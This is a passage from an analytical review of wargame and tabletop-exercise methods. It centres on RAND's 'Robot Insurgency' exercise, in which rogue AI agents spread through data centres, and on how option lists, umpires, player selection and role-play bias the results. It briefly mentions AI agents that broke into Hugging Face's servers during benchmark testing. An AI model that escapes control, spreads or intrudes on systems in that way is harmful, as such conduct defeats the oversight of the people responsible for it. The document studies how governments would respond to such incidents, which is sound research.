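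Real ministers also receive options from their staff, so a prepared list is not unrealistic. RAND's players also came up with ideas beyond their list. It is uncertain how much the list influenced where they began. Players could write down what they would do before seeing any options, as Lin-Greenberg's teams in effect did when they planned their own response to the lost aircraft. Giving different lists to different groups would measure the influence directly. Smith and colleagues instead plan to use more carefully developed courses of action in later runs, which is better for testing a plan than for finding out what officials would think of unaided.

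### Action costs too little

In *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, Rubel (2006), then head of wargaming at the US Naval War College, writes that players tend to be more aggressive than they would be with real lives at stake. He says this is because nobody really dies, no junior commander protests at an order that puts people in danger, and there is no "tomorrow" to save forces for after the last move. In Cold War games, players often lost groups of amphibious ships because they had left them in exposed positions.

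Other games show that this tendency has limits. The teams that lost a drone over Dakastan all avoided military strikes, and players facing cyberattacks of uncertain origin often hesitated. The bias also distorts a comparison between two versions of a game less than it distorts an estimate of how often people would act. If officials would really disconnect a data centre in 30 per cent of doubtful cases and 60 per cent of clear ones, and playing a game added 20 points to both, the measured rates would be wrong, at 50 and 80 per cent, but the difference would still be 30 points. If the true rates were 70 and 90 per cent, however, the higher one could rise only to 100, and the difference would shrink from 20 points to 10.

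Players don't have to face the consequences of their decisions after the game ends, a problem that also affected the last round of SIGNAL. Organisers can reduce this problem by not announcing which turn is the last. They could also have players brief the people who will take over from them, so that somebody asks about the consequences of a shutdown.

Lack of time distorts games in another way. In an essay that Weuve and colleagues include in their catalogue, Rubel contrasts professional wargames with chess, which has no set finishing time. A professional game must finish on a set day, so organisers who are running late skip ahead. They then have to assume decisions that the players never made, so the umpires end up supplying part of the game's story.

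Robot Insurgency skips a week between turns by design, and the AI agents spread during that week regardless of what the players advised. A group that isolated data centres immediately would reach the same second turn as a group that waited for better evidence. Nobody therefore learns whether waiting would have been wise, which is the main thing a government would want to know about waiting. As a remedy, Rubel proposes a planned series in which some games stop unfinished and later games continue from the same point. An organisation that wants a complete story quickly has little reason to adopt this approach.

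An exercise may also leave out the downsides of action because nobody in the room has to bear them. In the Naval War College's Global game of 2000, players stood on the brink of a war in which slow decisions could mean catastrophic losses. A small group of experts played the national leadership, and the game's directors pressed them to decide quickly and aggressively. Lower-level players could then strike first, and they won overwhelmingly. The official report praised fast, networked command. Rubel, who observed the game, thinks the simulated leadership was too unrealistic to support that conclusion.

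An AI exercise could produce a similar finding in favour of rapid shutdowns if nobody plays the hospital whose records are in the data centre or the company that would lose its customers. RAND's players asked for estimates of the economic damage, but asking for an estimate is easier than facing a hospital director who refuses to cooperate. Organisers could have someone play the director and give that player information the ministers lack. CISA's tabletop exercise included companies, but its published aims had little to do with the harm a shutdown would cause.

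### Facilitators and umpires

RAND's facilitator plays the National Security Adviser and also has to get the players to respond, and these two jobs can conflict. Asking "What should we recommend?" makes it harder for players to answer that there is not enough evidence for a recommendation. If the expert who briefs the players knows that the culprit is a rogue agent, a slight hesitation over a question about China could reveal this. Organisers could keep the cause from both the facilitator and the expert until the second turn, as medical researchers conceal which patients receive the drug. Smith and colleagues do not describe doing this.

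Adjudicators, who decide what follows from the players' choices, have even more influence. Downes-Martin (2013), in *Adjudication*, argues that they are "dominant players" whom designers wrongly treat as impartial controllers. He expects the usual methods to break down on new problems for which there is little experience or data, and an AI system acting on its own is such a problem. Tecott adds that adjudicators often work under time pressure in a "black box", and sometimes steer a game in the direction they want.

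Rubel distinguishes rigidly assessed games, in which fixed rules determine the result, from freely assessed games, in which the umpires use their judgement. Umpires in a free game may decide what has to happen next for the game to meet its objectives, then work backwards to events that could have led there. He thinks free games are good for finding flaws in a plan but cannot show who would win.

*Thumb on the scale* (Epstein 2026) measured how much the method matters when the umpire is an AI model. It used 378 player actions from nine scripted games. The games were about a July 2026 incident in which AI agents being tested on an OpenAI benchmark broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Each player stated the odds that an action would work, the umpire turned those odds into a target number, and a 20-sided die decided the result. Epstein kept every die roll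 fixed and changed only the umpire.

In one case, a player claimed a 60 per cent chance of success and rolled a 10. The rulebook set a target of 9 and added 2 to the roll, so the action succeeded. An AI umpire working without the rulebook's number set the target at 12 and added nothing, so the same action failed. When the AI umpire judged the same actions again, it changed 14 to 16 per cent of outcomes when it set the target freely, but only 3 to 6 per cent when it adjusted the rulebook's number.

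Most of these changes were not visible in the total number of successes. A panel of four AI umpires reversed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, but successes rose only from 271 to 279, because 24 failures became successes and 16 successes became failures. One of the exercise's published findings depended on just 15 rulings, and every repeated judgement changed how often that finding appeared. Epstein did not test human umpires, so they may be more or less consistent than these models. But a report that gives only a game's overall outcome provides little protection against an erratic umpire, whether human or AI.

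A model can also be consistently wrong. Rubel recalls a computer model that the Naval War College used to judge student games, in which American aircraft kept performing badly. The staff investigated and found that the program rated the aircraft only 25 per cent effective at night, because that part of the program predated pilots' use of modern night-vision equipment.

The Naval War College has nevertheless relied more heavily on models since then. Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, in *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, describe Global 21, a game with more than 700 participants that put modelling and simulation at the centre of adjudication. Navies can build such models from data on ships and missiles. Designers have much less data on how a rogue agent would spread, so a computer model of one would mostly reproduce their assumptions.

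A better remedy for AI exercises is to make the umpires' judgement visible. Some professional games use a method that Epstein describes, in which everyone estimates the odds separately and reveals their estimate at the same time, and the game uses the median. Umpires can also record the reason for every ruling, so that analysts can study the umpires as well as the players. RAND avoids most of these problems by writing the second turn in advance, but this means that its scenario authors make the umpire's decisions before the players arrive.

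### What the notes keep

RAND's notetakers would have recorded a player's remark that "we need a way to trace AI agents", but they may not have recorded a remark that "the existing procedure would do". They also recorded capabilities that the discussion only implied. RAND analysts who had watched the sessions then reviewed the notes and chose the issues they thought decisions had depended on. This method produces a list of needs efficiently, but it gives the analysts a good deal of freedom, especially in deciding what a discussion implied.

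Two outside coders who don't know what the organisers hoped to find could each read the transcript and label what players said. Their agreement has to exceed chance. If each labels 70 per cent of passages as a request for a new capability, they will agree 58 per cent of the time even if they label at random (0.7² + 0.3²). Cohen's kappa, the usual measure, is the share of the possible agreement above chance that they achieve. If they agree on 80 per cent of passages, kappa is only (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52. Smith and colleagues report no outside coding, and Lin-Greenberg searched his own records.

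Notes from a game miss much of the relevant information. Weuve and colleagues quote Downes-Martin's estimate that 90 per cent of a game's data is in the players' heads and is lost unless somebody records it immediately. A structured questionnaire at the end of each turn would preserve more of it than a general discussion after the game.

Selective records become more misleading when analysts combine them. Rubel describes a large military organisation that gave a result more weight the more often it appeared across games. Its system mainly collected comments from senior experts, and the same people were repeatedly invited, so one person's favourite idea could look like a repeated finding. RAND's plan to look for needs that recur across its scenarios carries a similar risk. If several scenario writers leave players unsure who is responsible, several groups will ask for better attribution.

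### Who wants which result

Downes-Martin (2014), in *The Three Witches of War Gaming*, blames much of the interference in games on the director's superiors, senior players and sponsors. He once watched a senior leader and the sponsor's representative override a game director's objections and change a major game halfway through. The change lost information the sponsor needed and made it impossible to relate later events in the game to earlier ones.

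He also borrows a warning from research on scientific fraud. In nearly all cases, the culprits thought they already knew the answer, were under career pressure, and worked in a field where nobody expects to reproduce an experiment exactly. Wargames on important questions can easily meet all three conditions. Downes-Martin and colleagues add that these are risk factors and do not prove that anybody has rigged a game. They worry most about a game that looks valid but deceives the people who rely on it.

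A sponsor can influence the result without being dishonest, simply by choosing whom to invite. RAND's *How Can Gaming Help Test Your Theory?* (2016), a commentary by the wargamer Yuna Huh Wong, observes that when the developers of a concept sponsor a game to test it, they do not usually invite people hostile to it. An exercise on rogue AI might similarly leave out engineers who think the scenario is technically impossible. They could be wrong, but without them nobody would learn whether the other players had good answers to their objections.

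RAND initiated Robot Insurgency and funded it with gifts and its own income. The donors include Open Philanthropy, Longview and Jaan Tallinn, who also fund other work on the risks of advanced AI. RAND says that donors have no influence over findings or recommendations, and nothing in the report suggests otherwise. But donors can still affect which questions researchers have the money to study. A company that rehearses an incident involving its own model has a more direct interest in the outcome, since it may prefer a scenario in which its staff regain control.

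Sponsors can also ignore a result they dislike. Before the battle of Midway in 1942, Japanese naval staff played through their plan, and someone asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese fleet during the raid. The plan depended on surprise, and there was no time to write another. According to Rubel, the planners did not even add more searches in the area from which an ambush might come.

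Downes-Martin's main remedy is for the game director to question the sponsor in person before designing anything, asking what the sponsor wants, why, and why nobody has solved the problem already. Using this method, he once discovered that the sponsor's staff had misunderstood their superior's first priority. He also recommends funding that the sponsor doesn't control and a written record of every change that somebody insists on. Downes-Martin and colleagues would let sponsors play the enemy but not their own side, and would bar them from adjudicating. RAND's commentary suggests asking at the end of a game what would have to be true for the group's conclusions to be wrong. The question is easy to add, but a group that has just spent two hours reaching those conclusions may not try very hard to find flaws in them.

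### What practitioners expect from a game

Many of these criticisms come from people who design wargames and think them worthwhile. Perla co-wrote the catalogue of failures and, seven years later, a defence of the method. Practitioners mostly reply that critics expect the wrong kind of knowledge from a game.

Rubel calls that knowledge "indicative". A game can indicate what might happen and which causes might lead to which effects, but it can't prove what will happen. He relies on John Hanley's work on kinds of uncertainty. In some problems the odds are known, and in others the unknown is what an opponent will choose. The hardest problems, which Hanley calls structurally indeterminate, are too poorly understood to define in either way. Hanley considers wargames a weakly structured tool for weakly structured problems. An ambiguous AI incident fits this description well, because officials may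 not have a complete list of possible causes.

The lack of a better tool is a stronger reason to hold a game than to believe its result, because it doesn't make the game accurate. Rubel largely agrees, and warns that games can produce "valid-looking garbage". But he also describes a homeland security game in which a state emergency agency learned that it had to request federal help formally instead of waiting for it to arrive. That finding didn't need the same caution, because no bias in the scenario could make it untrue and the agency could confirm it by reading the rules.

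Rubel would also give no weight to how often something happens across games. In his example, two games each end with several ships of the same type sunk, but in one of them the umpires sank the ships on purpose to see how players handled the reports. The matching losses therefore don't show a weakness in the ship's design. His objection is persuasive for games with different purposes, but weaker for repeated runs that organisers designed as a set. Rubel accepts that simple games, repeated many times to study command and control, have produced valid statistics.

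Other practitioners think that players' reasons matter more than their decisions. Downes-Martin blames unreliable games first on the belief that adjudicators are impartial, and second on treating decisions as the main output. Weuve and colleagues compare good analysis of a game to analytical history, which asks why people made their choices and what might have changed them. On this view, priming players to suspect a rogue agent matters less, because their reasons for disconnecting a data centre may be good whatever prompted them. But priming also affects which reasons come up. A group that expects a rogue agent may spend an hour on how to contain it and never ask whether the log server has run out of disk space.

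Perla and McGrady defend games because they are immersive. They argue that playing a game is more like real experience than reading a book is, because players live through a story and bear responsibility for their decisions. They distinguish the presented narrative, which the designers write, from the constructed narrative, which the players create through what they say and do. In Robot Insurgency, the players' wish to cooperate with China against the agents is part of the constructed narrative, so it is better evidence about the players than the deaths, the missing culprit and the spreading agents, which are part of the presented narrative.

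Immersion may worsen the main problem for ambiguous incidents. Perla and McGrady cite research suggesting that people first believe a story and only later sort fact from fiction, and that they check less carefully when they don't have to act on it in the real world. They say one experiment they describe "doesn't prove much". But if the account is right, an immersed player may accept an alarm that an official on duty would have checked. A vivid exercise could then be poor evidence about how officials decide whether there is a crisis, even if it is good practice for managing one.

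Practitioners also stress that a game's design has to fit its purpose. RAND's commentary says that games do not produce comprehensive lists of an organisation's requirements or shortfalls, because each game follows only one path of events. It recommends structured brainstorming with the people concerned instead. Yet RAND's own AGI exercises are largely meant to list such shortfalls. Smith and colleagues say that their list is not exhaustive, and running the exercise with many groups and scenarios partly answers the objection. The commentary also cites the game designer Ellie Bartels's observation that when a game covers both strategy and operations, players often choose one of the two. If the same people have to investigate a log that doesn't show what happened and also advise the president, they could easily neglect the investigation.

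A game can be useful even when its designers get important things wrong. *Professional Wargaming* (Curry, 2020) compares the Naval War College's 1936 rules with the later war in the Pacific. The rules gave aircraft a minor role, left out convoys and expected a decisive battle between large warships, mostly by day. Curry still considers the games valuable, as did many of the officers who played them, because they trained people to make decisions at sea, which did not require every rule to be right. Design errors matter more when a game is used as evidence of how officials respond to ambiguous AI incidents, because that evidence depends directly on whether the players faced the kind of doubt that officials would face.

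## Do students and analysts respond as office-holders would?

RAND seats its players as members of the cabinet, but most of them have never held an office of that kind. In the four runs of Robot Insurgency, current or former officials took 17 of the 50 places and analysts took the other 33. Smith and colleagues count principals, the most senior officials, separately from other government staff:

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
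|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| All players | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Officials made up about a third of the players overall, but their share was between 8 and 23 per cent in the first three runs and 100 per cent in the fourth. Three runs included at least one former principal, but only two of those had a former principal playing a role they knew from direct experience.

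All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines, so officials and analysts seem to have agreed on that. It is harder to tell whether they agreed on other points. For example, two groups discussed how the public would respond, but Smith and colleagues do not say which two, so the concern may have come from officials, analysts or both.

### Who accepts an invitation

The RAND team began with officials whose offices dealt with AI policy, then added officials from agencies whose national security work AGI might affect. It also invited policymakers who had shown an interest in AI and people recommended by RAND's own AI policy experts. It chose the analysts for their familiarity with AI. Members of a real Principals Committee attend because of the offices they hold, so the Treasury Secretary would be there even without having thought about rogue AI agents before.

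Players also select themselves by choosing whether to accept an invitation. Suppose 20 per cent of senior officials already consider loss of control a serious danger, and 40 per cent of those officials accept, compared with 10 per cent of their colleagues. The worried officials would fill half the places, because 0.2 × 0.4 and 0.8 × 0.1 both equal 0.08. Sending more invitations would not change that proportion.

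It is less obvious how this affects the results. People who worry about rogue agents may suspect one sooner, but people who know AI systems well may be quicker to think of an ordinary fault. Organisers could invite people by office, record who declined, and ask everyone about their views on AI beforehand. They could then at least check whether the more worried players recommended different responses.

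Which players are suitable also depends on the decision being studied. Former deputy secretaries are a reasonable choice for a game about advising a president on an attack like the one in Los Angeles. A computer science student who will soon work night shifts at a data centre may be a closer match if the question is whether anyone investigates a silent activity log.

### What a class of students can offer

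Universities can work with students for a whole semester, and several already run them through simulated crises of this kind. ANU's *Inside SDSC's AI-Powered National Intelligence Community Exercise* describes a course at the Australian National University in which students spent a week representing the country's intelligence agencies. An earthquake in the northern Pacific set off a misattributed cyberattack, and intelligence then suggested a plot to assassinate a politician in Australia. Georgia Tech's *Faculty, Students Pilot AI Crisis Simulation* (2025) describes an exercise on the national security risks of advanced AI itself.

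A large class does not necessarily provide many observations. Stanford Magazine describes a two-day simulation with more than 100 students. If they all influenced the same crisis, the simulation produced only one outcome. The same applies to the 18 law students in Georgetown Law's *'The Sim' Returns* (2026), who met as a National Security Council after a simulated attack on American satellites.

The Cyber 9/12 competition is closer to what a researcher needs. Edwards and Shrestha, in *From simulation to strategy*, describe a weekend in October 2025 when more than twenty student teams, about five times as many groups as in Robot Insurgency, advised the Principals Committee on a cyber crisis. But these teams were competing, so they may have recommended whatever they expected the judges to like.

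An instructor could turn an ordinary class into an experiment by randomly dividing 100 students into 25 teams of four and giving every team the same scenario, in which a hospital's systems have shut down. About half of the teams would learn that an AI agent caused the shutdown, and the rest would learn that investigators don't know the cause. All the teams would play at the same time, so nobody could hear about the other version beforehand. Each student would write down a recommendation alone before the team agreed on one. Twenty-five teams are fewer than the 46 needed to detect a drop from 80 to 40 per cent, but a second class the following year would make up the number, provided that this year's students had not told the new ones about the exercise.

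A semester also allows time for false alarms, which are hard to fit into exercises for busy officials. Students could face ten short incidents over a term, most of them harmless, and would gradually stop assuming that a rogue agent had caused every fault. Grading is the main hazard, because students who believe their instructor favours caution will probably be cautious. Their marks should therefore not depend on which response they choose.

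### Average choices and reactions

These advantages matter little if students behave too differently from officials. The two groups could differ in their average choice, in how they react when a fact in the scenario changes, or in how they reach a decision together. Not every study needs all of these to match. If students were always 25 percentage points less likely than officials to disconnect a data centre, a study of students would underestimate how often officials do so, but would still correctly measure how far doubt about the cause lowers the rate.

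Students and professionals can differ a great deal in their average choices. In *Can We Generalize from Student Experiments to the Real World* (Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz 2006), students at an American public university and military officers faced the same counterterrorism decision. More than a third of the students recommended doing nothing, compared with fewer than one in ten officers. The officers were also more inclined to "satisfice", or accept an option that was good enough rather than look for the best one.

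This is a serious problem for research on ambiguous incidents, where researchers are often most interested in whether people do nothing. A study that relied on these students would have overestimated how often officers do nothing by a factor of more than three. The difference in decision style could also matter, because someone who stops at the first acceptable option depends more on the order in which staff present the options. However, officers may be unusually inclined to act, and the experiment does not show that a health minister or a company's lawyer would respond more like the officers than like the students.

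Office-holders and other people seem to differ less in how they react to a changed fact, though the evidence is weaker than it first appears. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected 26 studies that each ran the same randomised experiment on both elites, such as politicians, civil servants and officers, and the public or another convenient sample. His 2022 article compared the two groups' reactions in 162 cases and, after correcting for the number of tests, found a statistically significant difference in only 19 (about 12 per cent).

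But most of the changed facts had little effect on anyone. *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz, 2022) found only 30 cases in which the change significantly affected the elites. If neither group reacts to a change, they will look alike even if they would respond differently to one that mattered to them. In 19 of those 30 cases (63 per cent), the elites' reaction differed significantly from the public's.

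The 63 per cent figure is probably too high, because some of the cases selected for a strong elite reaction will have shown one only by chance. The 12 per cent figure is probably too low, because so many of the changes had no effect and small studies miss real differences. Guntermann and Lenz cite an estimate that the average political science study has only an 11 per cent chance of detecting the effect it is looking for. A range of 12 to 63 per cent is too wide to settle whether ordinary players are good substitutes.

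Guntermann and Lenz also compared average choices, using the people in each experiment who had not seen the changed fact. The correlation between elites and the public was 0.87, so options popular with one group were usually popular with the other, but the groups may not have chosen them equally often. The correlation would be a perfect 1 even if officials were always 25 percentage points more likely than students to choose an option. They mention the experiment by Mintz and colleagues as an important exception to the general similarity.

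Demographic differences, rather than holding office, may explain some of the remaining gap. Kertzer also compared elite and public answers to 1,504 matched foreign policy questions. The correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.80 depending on the year, and from 0.76 to 0.90 after he adjusted for demographic differences. A middle-aged analyst may therefore be a better stand-in for an office-holder than a student is, simply because the analyst is closer in age, education and income.

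Peez's later study, *Elite-Public Gaps on Salient Foreign Policy Issues*, measured both average choices and reactions during a real crisis. Between November 2022 and January 2023, Peez asked 253 staff members from the US executive branch and 1,004 members of the public whether they supported more sanctions on Russia. Some respondents learned before answering that 80 per cent of the public wanted more sanctions.

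| Group | Support without the poll | Change after seeing the poll |
|---|---|---|
| Executive staff | 68.0% | +8.3 points |
| Public | 54.8% | +15.6 points |

The poll moved both groups in the same direction, but it moved the public nearly twice as far. Peez concludes that the public is far more responsive to public opinion. The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the evidence for a gap in average support. If half of each sample saw the poll, the 95 per cent interval for the gap in average support runs from about 4 to 22 points. The interval for the difference between the two groups' reactions runs from about −5 to 20, so the staff may have reacted just as strongly as the public. Matching the staff with similar members of the public also reduced the gaps, as Kertzer's work would suggest.

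Whether students can stand in for officials may depend on why people react to the fact that an experiment changes. In the replication by Guntermann and Lenz, before correction for multiple tests, elites and the public reacted differently in 5 of 24 cases involving well-known psychological biases and in 27 of the other 66 cases. Officials and the public also seem to share some temptations. In five experiments, Curtis Bram found that local politicians, state legislators and members of the public were similarly willing to entrench their own party's power.

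Students are a reasonable choice for studying, for example, whether a vivid description of the victims makes people more willing to blame someone. They are a worse choice when the reaction depends on knowledge that officials have and students lack. An official who has read hundreds of intelligence assessments may know how often judgments made with "moderate confidence" turn out to be wrong. A change from "high" to "moderate" confidence might therefore affect that official's advice much more than a student's, or much less.

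### How groups reach a decision

Surveys of individuals provide almost no evidence about group process, which can matter more than who the individuals are. Suppose five people each have an independent 40 per cent chance of favouring a shutdown. The group will order one about 32 per cent of the time if the majority decides, 1 per cent if everyone must agree, and 92 per cent if any one member can order it. A class of students could match officials perfectly as individuals and still decide very differently as a group, because students tend to vote while officials defer to whoever is in charge.

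Exercises with officials have their own problems. Inkstick's *It's Time to Rethink Our Wargames* reports that games often fail to attract women or people of colour, and that some who do attend struggle to be heard among defence leaders who are more used to carrying out plans than to encouraging debate. This may be undesirable, but if it also happens in real meetings, an exercise that reproduces it is realistic. But a former general in a room of junior analysts may have more influence than he would among other cabinet members, who could tell him he was wrong. Mixed groups like those in the first three runs of Robot Insurgency may therefore behave like neither a group of analysts nor a group of officials.

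Organisers can partly measure how much a group defers to its senior members by comparing each player's private recommendation with the group's. If the group nearly always follows its most senior member, students of equal rank are a poor model for it. Researchers could then give one student in each team the authority to decide, which would imitate the hierarchy without requiring any officials.

### The exchange in *Science*

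Researchers have argued for years about using ordinary players. In *Next-generation wargames*, a 2018 article in *Science*, Reddie, Goldblum and four colleagues made the case for having large numbers of people play the same game. Cheap software and cloud computing had made this possible, and the researchers wanted to use it to build data sets large enough for replicable statistical analysis.

Jenny Oberholtzer and four co-authors replied in the same journal in 2019 with a letter, "Applying wargames to real-world policies". Reddie and colleagues later cited it for the view that conclusions about strategic decisions require policy elites as players. On this view, results from a thousand players who are unlike decision-makers are precise but don't show what decision-makers would do. The Hoover Institution's guidance similarly recommends players whose expertise and demographics mirror those of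 real decision-makers.

The critics have a strong case when the aim is to predict how often a government would do something, as the experiment with students and officers shows. Their case is weaker when the aim is to compare two versions of a game, because that takes more groups of players than researchers can easily fill with officials. With several hundred students, researchers could at least find out whether doubt about the cause of an incident changes anyone's decisions.

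Ordinary players also make the data noisier. Letchford and colleagues recruited security professionals and students for SIGNAL, and also paid workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Some players ignored the game's goals and used nuclear weapons at random, provoked others for fun, or tried to arrange a peaceful three-way tie, which the scoring made impossible. Suppose that a fifth of the teams in an experiment choose by tossing a coin. A real drop in shutdowns from 80 to 40 per cent would then look like a drop from 74 to 42, and the researchers would need about 37 teams for each version instead of 23. Using students and online workers may still be worthwhile, because they are much easier to recruit than officials.

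The trade-off between having many players and having expert ones is also weaker than the exchange suggests. Reddie and colleagues note that the International Crisis Wargame, which had hundreds of players, used people with nuclear and cyber expertise. They also describe a cyber escalation game by Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano, whose more than 250 players included undergraduates, officials, officers and company employees. Each player received one of four briefing packets, which varied whether the crisis involved a cyberattack and whether players could respond with one.

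A mixed sample like this could help settle the dispute by letting researchers compare how students and officials react to the same change. Goldblum and Reddie suggest treating players' characteristics as a variable, and SIGNAL players report their national security expertise in the software before they play. But the comparison needs many teams. If half the teams are students and half are officials, detecting a difference between the two groups that is as large as the average reaction takes four times as many teams as detecting the average reaction itself. The 46 teams would become 184, including 92 teams of officials, or 460 officials at five per team. Reddie and colleagues declined to take a side in their later work, and Reddie (2024) still listed the choice between elite and ordinary players as an open question.

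### Acting the part

Giving anyone a role can change their behaviour. A student who plays the Defense Secretary may recommend force because she thinks defence secretaries do that, in which case her choice is evidence about the popular image of the office. Role-playing can still be useful, and Kesten Green has had some success using students in roles to forecast the outcomes of real conflicts. But the results are harder to interpret, because a player can act out an inaccurate stereotype as convincingly as an accurate one.

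Players apply stereotypes even when the organisers have tried to remove them. SIGNAL's countries are fictional, but in early tests people treated a large country at the top of the map as Russia and the region to its west as Europe. The designers changed the shapes of the countries and avoided using red, which players might associate with an enemy. Designers cannot take this precaution in AI exercises that name China. When players in Robot Insurgency said that an attack by China would call for moving first in the Taiwan Strait, they may have been weighing the evidence in the scenario or repeating a familiar argument about Beijing.

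RAND's instruction to engage in only "light roleplay" probably makes players less likely to caricature their offices, since they do not always have to defend their department's interests. It also makes it harder to tell whose view a player is giving. An analyst in the Treasury Secretary's seat may speak as an imagined secretary at one moment and as an analyst the next. Organisers could ask players to write down both their own recommendation and the one they think the real office-holder would make. They could also assign seats by lot. If players in the Defense Secretary's seat then recommend force much more often than players in the Secretary of State's, the role is producing part of the response.

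Real officials also hold stereotypes. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2026) compared surveys of 4,852 foreign policy elites with surveys of 13,687 members of the American public. The elites overestimated how isolationist the public was, which the researchers attribute mainly to stereotyping. Officials may therefore be the right people to play officials but poor judges of how citizens would respond to a rogue AI. Mintz and colleagues suggest that students could represent the public in experiments, and an exercise could have students play the public while officials play the government.

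Former officials may also treat the incident as a repeat of a crisis they remember. Someone who once spent weeks tracing a cyberattack to a foreign government may see the attack on Los Angeles as the same problem and suspect a state from the start. This is partly realistic, since serving officials also reason from experience, but a former official's experience may come from a time before AI agents could act on their own. To find out how common this is, organisers could ask each player after the first turn which past event the incident most resembles. They could then compare the recommendations of players who named a state attack with those of players who named a technical failure.

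## Have exercises matched what people did in real incidents?

Most studies of stand-in players compare them with officials who are also answering a survey or playing a game. A more direct check is to wait for a real event of the same kind and see whether officials do what the players did.

Comparing a game with a real incident is a fair test only if the game came first, because a designer who knows how a crisis ended can easily write a scenario that ends the same way, and players who know the outcome may simply remember it. Somebody also has to write down in advance what would count as a match, because almost any game resembles some real event in some respect, and people tend to retell the ones that came true. If twenty games each have a one in ten chance of resembling a later event by luck, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one will (1 − 0.9²⁰).

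### The drone that Iran shot down

Lin-Greenberg's drone games come closest to matching a real incident. His teams played in autumn 2017, and Military Times reported in January 2019 that they had chosen military strikes in response to the loss of a crew but not the loss of a drone. On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran said the drone had entered its airspace, which the United States denied.

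President Trump approved strikes on Iranian radar and missile sites, then called them off. He said he did so ten minutes beforehand, when a general told him to expect about 150 deaths, which he thought disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. The United States carried out a cyberattack instead, and a few days later imposed new sanctions on Iran's leaders. Lin-Greenberg notes that Trump also said it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been on board.

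The outcome matches the games, and so does the reason Trump gave. One of Lin-Greenberg's players had told his team, "We are not going to war over a Predator." But the players were planners making a recommendation, and no drone team recommended strikes. In June 2019 several of the president's senior advisers reportedly favoured strikes, and Trump had ordered them. If the general had given a much lower estimate of the deaths, the same event might now count against the games. It is fairest to call this a partial match, and nobody had said beforehand whether to compare the games with the advisers' recommendations or with the president's final decision.

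The real drone, a Global Hawk, also cost about $130 million, whereas the players' Predator cost just over $4 million, and one player called it mostly disposable. If price mattered much to officials, they had more reason to retaliate in 2019 than the players had, so their restraint is somewhat better evidence for Lin-Greenberg's theory than restraint after losing a Predator would have been. Iran's behaviour also fits the theory. A commander of its Revolutionary Guards said that a crewed American plane had been flying nearby and that Iran had chosen not to fire at it.

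Even a complete match would be weak evidence that the games are a good guide, because many people would have expected restraint without them. For example, an analyst who had never heard of the games might have put the chance of no military strike at 70 per cent, and one who trusted them at 90 per cent. No strike would then be only about 1.3 times as likely if the games are a good guide as if they are worthless. A reader who started with even odds that the games are a good guide would move to 56 per cent.

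Iran also did not shoot down a crewed plane in the same month, so the event lacks the comparison that made the games informative. The nearest substitute is a rocket attack that killed an American contractor at a base in Iraq in December 2019. Two days later the United States bombed five sites belonging to the Iranian-backed militia it blamed, and within a week of the attack it had killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. This fits the pattern the games would suggest, but the attack was not a shootdown, and tension had been rising for months.

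Lin-Greenberg does not present the games as a successful forecast. He writes that wargames "are not predictive" and can show only that an action is plausible, because chance and the particular people involved affect how a crisis unfolds.

### Why Turkey's shootdowns do not count

In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The World, in an analysis of Lin-Greenberg's work, likens the two incidents to an A-B test.

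The two shootdowns can't test the games, which took place two years later. Lin-Greenberg opens his paper with them, so they may have suggested the theory, and players with experience of air defence or drones may well have remembered them. The shootdowns also differed in more than whether the aircraft had a crew. The jet's pilot was killed, so the effect of losing a crewed aircraft can't be separated from the effect of losing a life. The jet was also the second Russian aircraft that Turkey had shot down in two months. And Russia could avoid acknowledging the loss of the drone, which is harder after a pilot's death.

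An older incident resembles the games even more closely but has the same defect. In 2012 Iran reportedly tried to shoot down a Predator over the Gulf. Lin-Greenberg told Military Times that the United States responded with "nasty diplomatic notes" and had F-22 fighters escort later flights. One of his drone teams also proposed a fighter escort, but its members may have either come up with the idea independently or copied the Air Force. Copying would be realistic, since real planners also look up precedents, but it would not show that a game can predict a response nobody has seen before.

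### Students who forecast real disputes

Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher from New Zealand, tested role-playing on real conflicts that had already ended, so he did not have to wait for new crises. For *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002), he disguised six such conflicts and gave them to people who did not know how they had turned out. Each player received a description of the dispute and a role, and the players then met and negotiated as the parties would have. Green treated their decision as a forecast, which was correct if it matched the real parties' decision. He also gave the conflicts to game theorists, and to other people who simply judged what would happen.

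| Method | People | Forecasts | Correct, averaged over the six conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing, mostly by students | 933 | 158 | 64% |
| Game theorists | 21 | 99 | 37% |
| Unaided judgement | 290 | 207 | 28% |

Unaided judgement did about as well as guessing from the list of possible outcomes. In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (2005), Green extended the comparison to eight conflicts. Role-players were right about 62 per cent of the time, roughly twice as often as the game theorists. Disputes in this line of research included a protest by Dutch artists who occupied part of a museum, a pay claim by American football players and a stand-off over water in the Middle East.

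These are the best results for any form of role-playing, and they are particularly encouraging about stand-in players, because students did well in roles they had never held. But whoever wrote the descriptions could have known the outcomes, and the choice of details might have steered players towards them. Everyone worked from the same descriptions, so this can't easily explain the gap between methods unless people who act out a dispute pick up such hints better than people who read about it. There were also few game theorists, and a forecast by role-playing took about six people's time instead of one person's.

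The small number of conflicts is a more serious limit, because the 158 forecasts are repeated runs of only six scenarios. If accuracy varies between conflicts with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, an average over six has a standard error of about 10 points (25/√6). The true figure for conflicts in general could then lie between about 44 and 84 per cent, even if Green had chosen the six at random.

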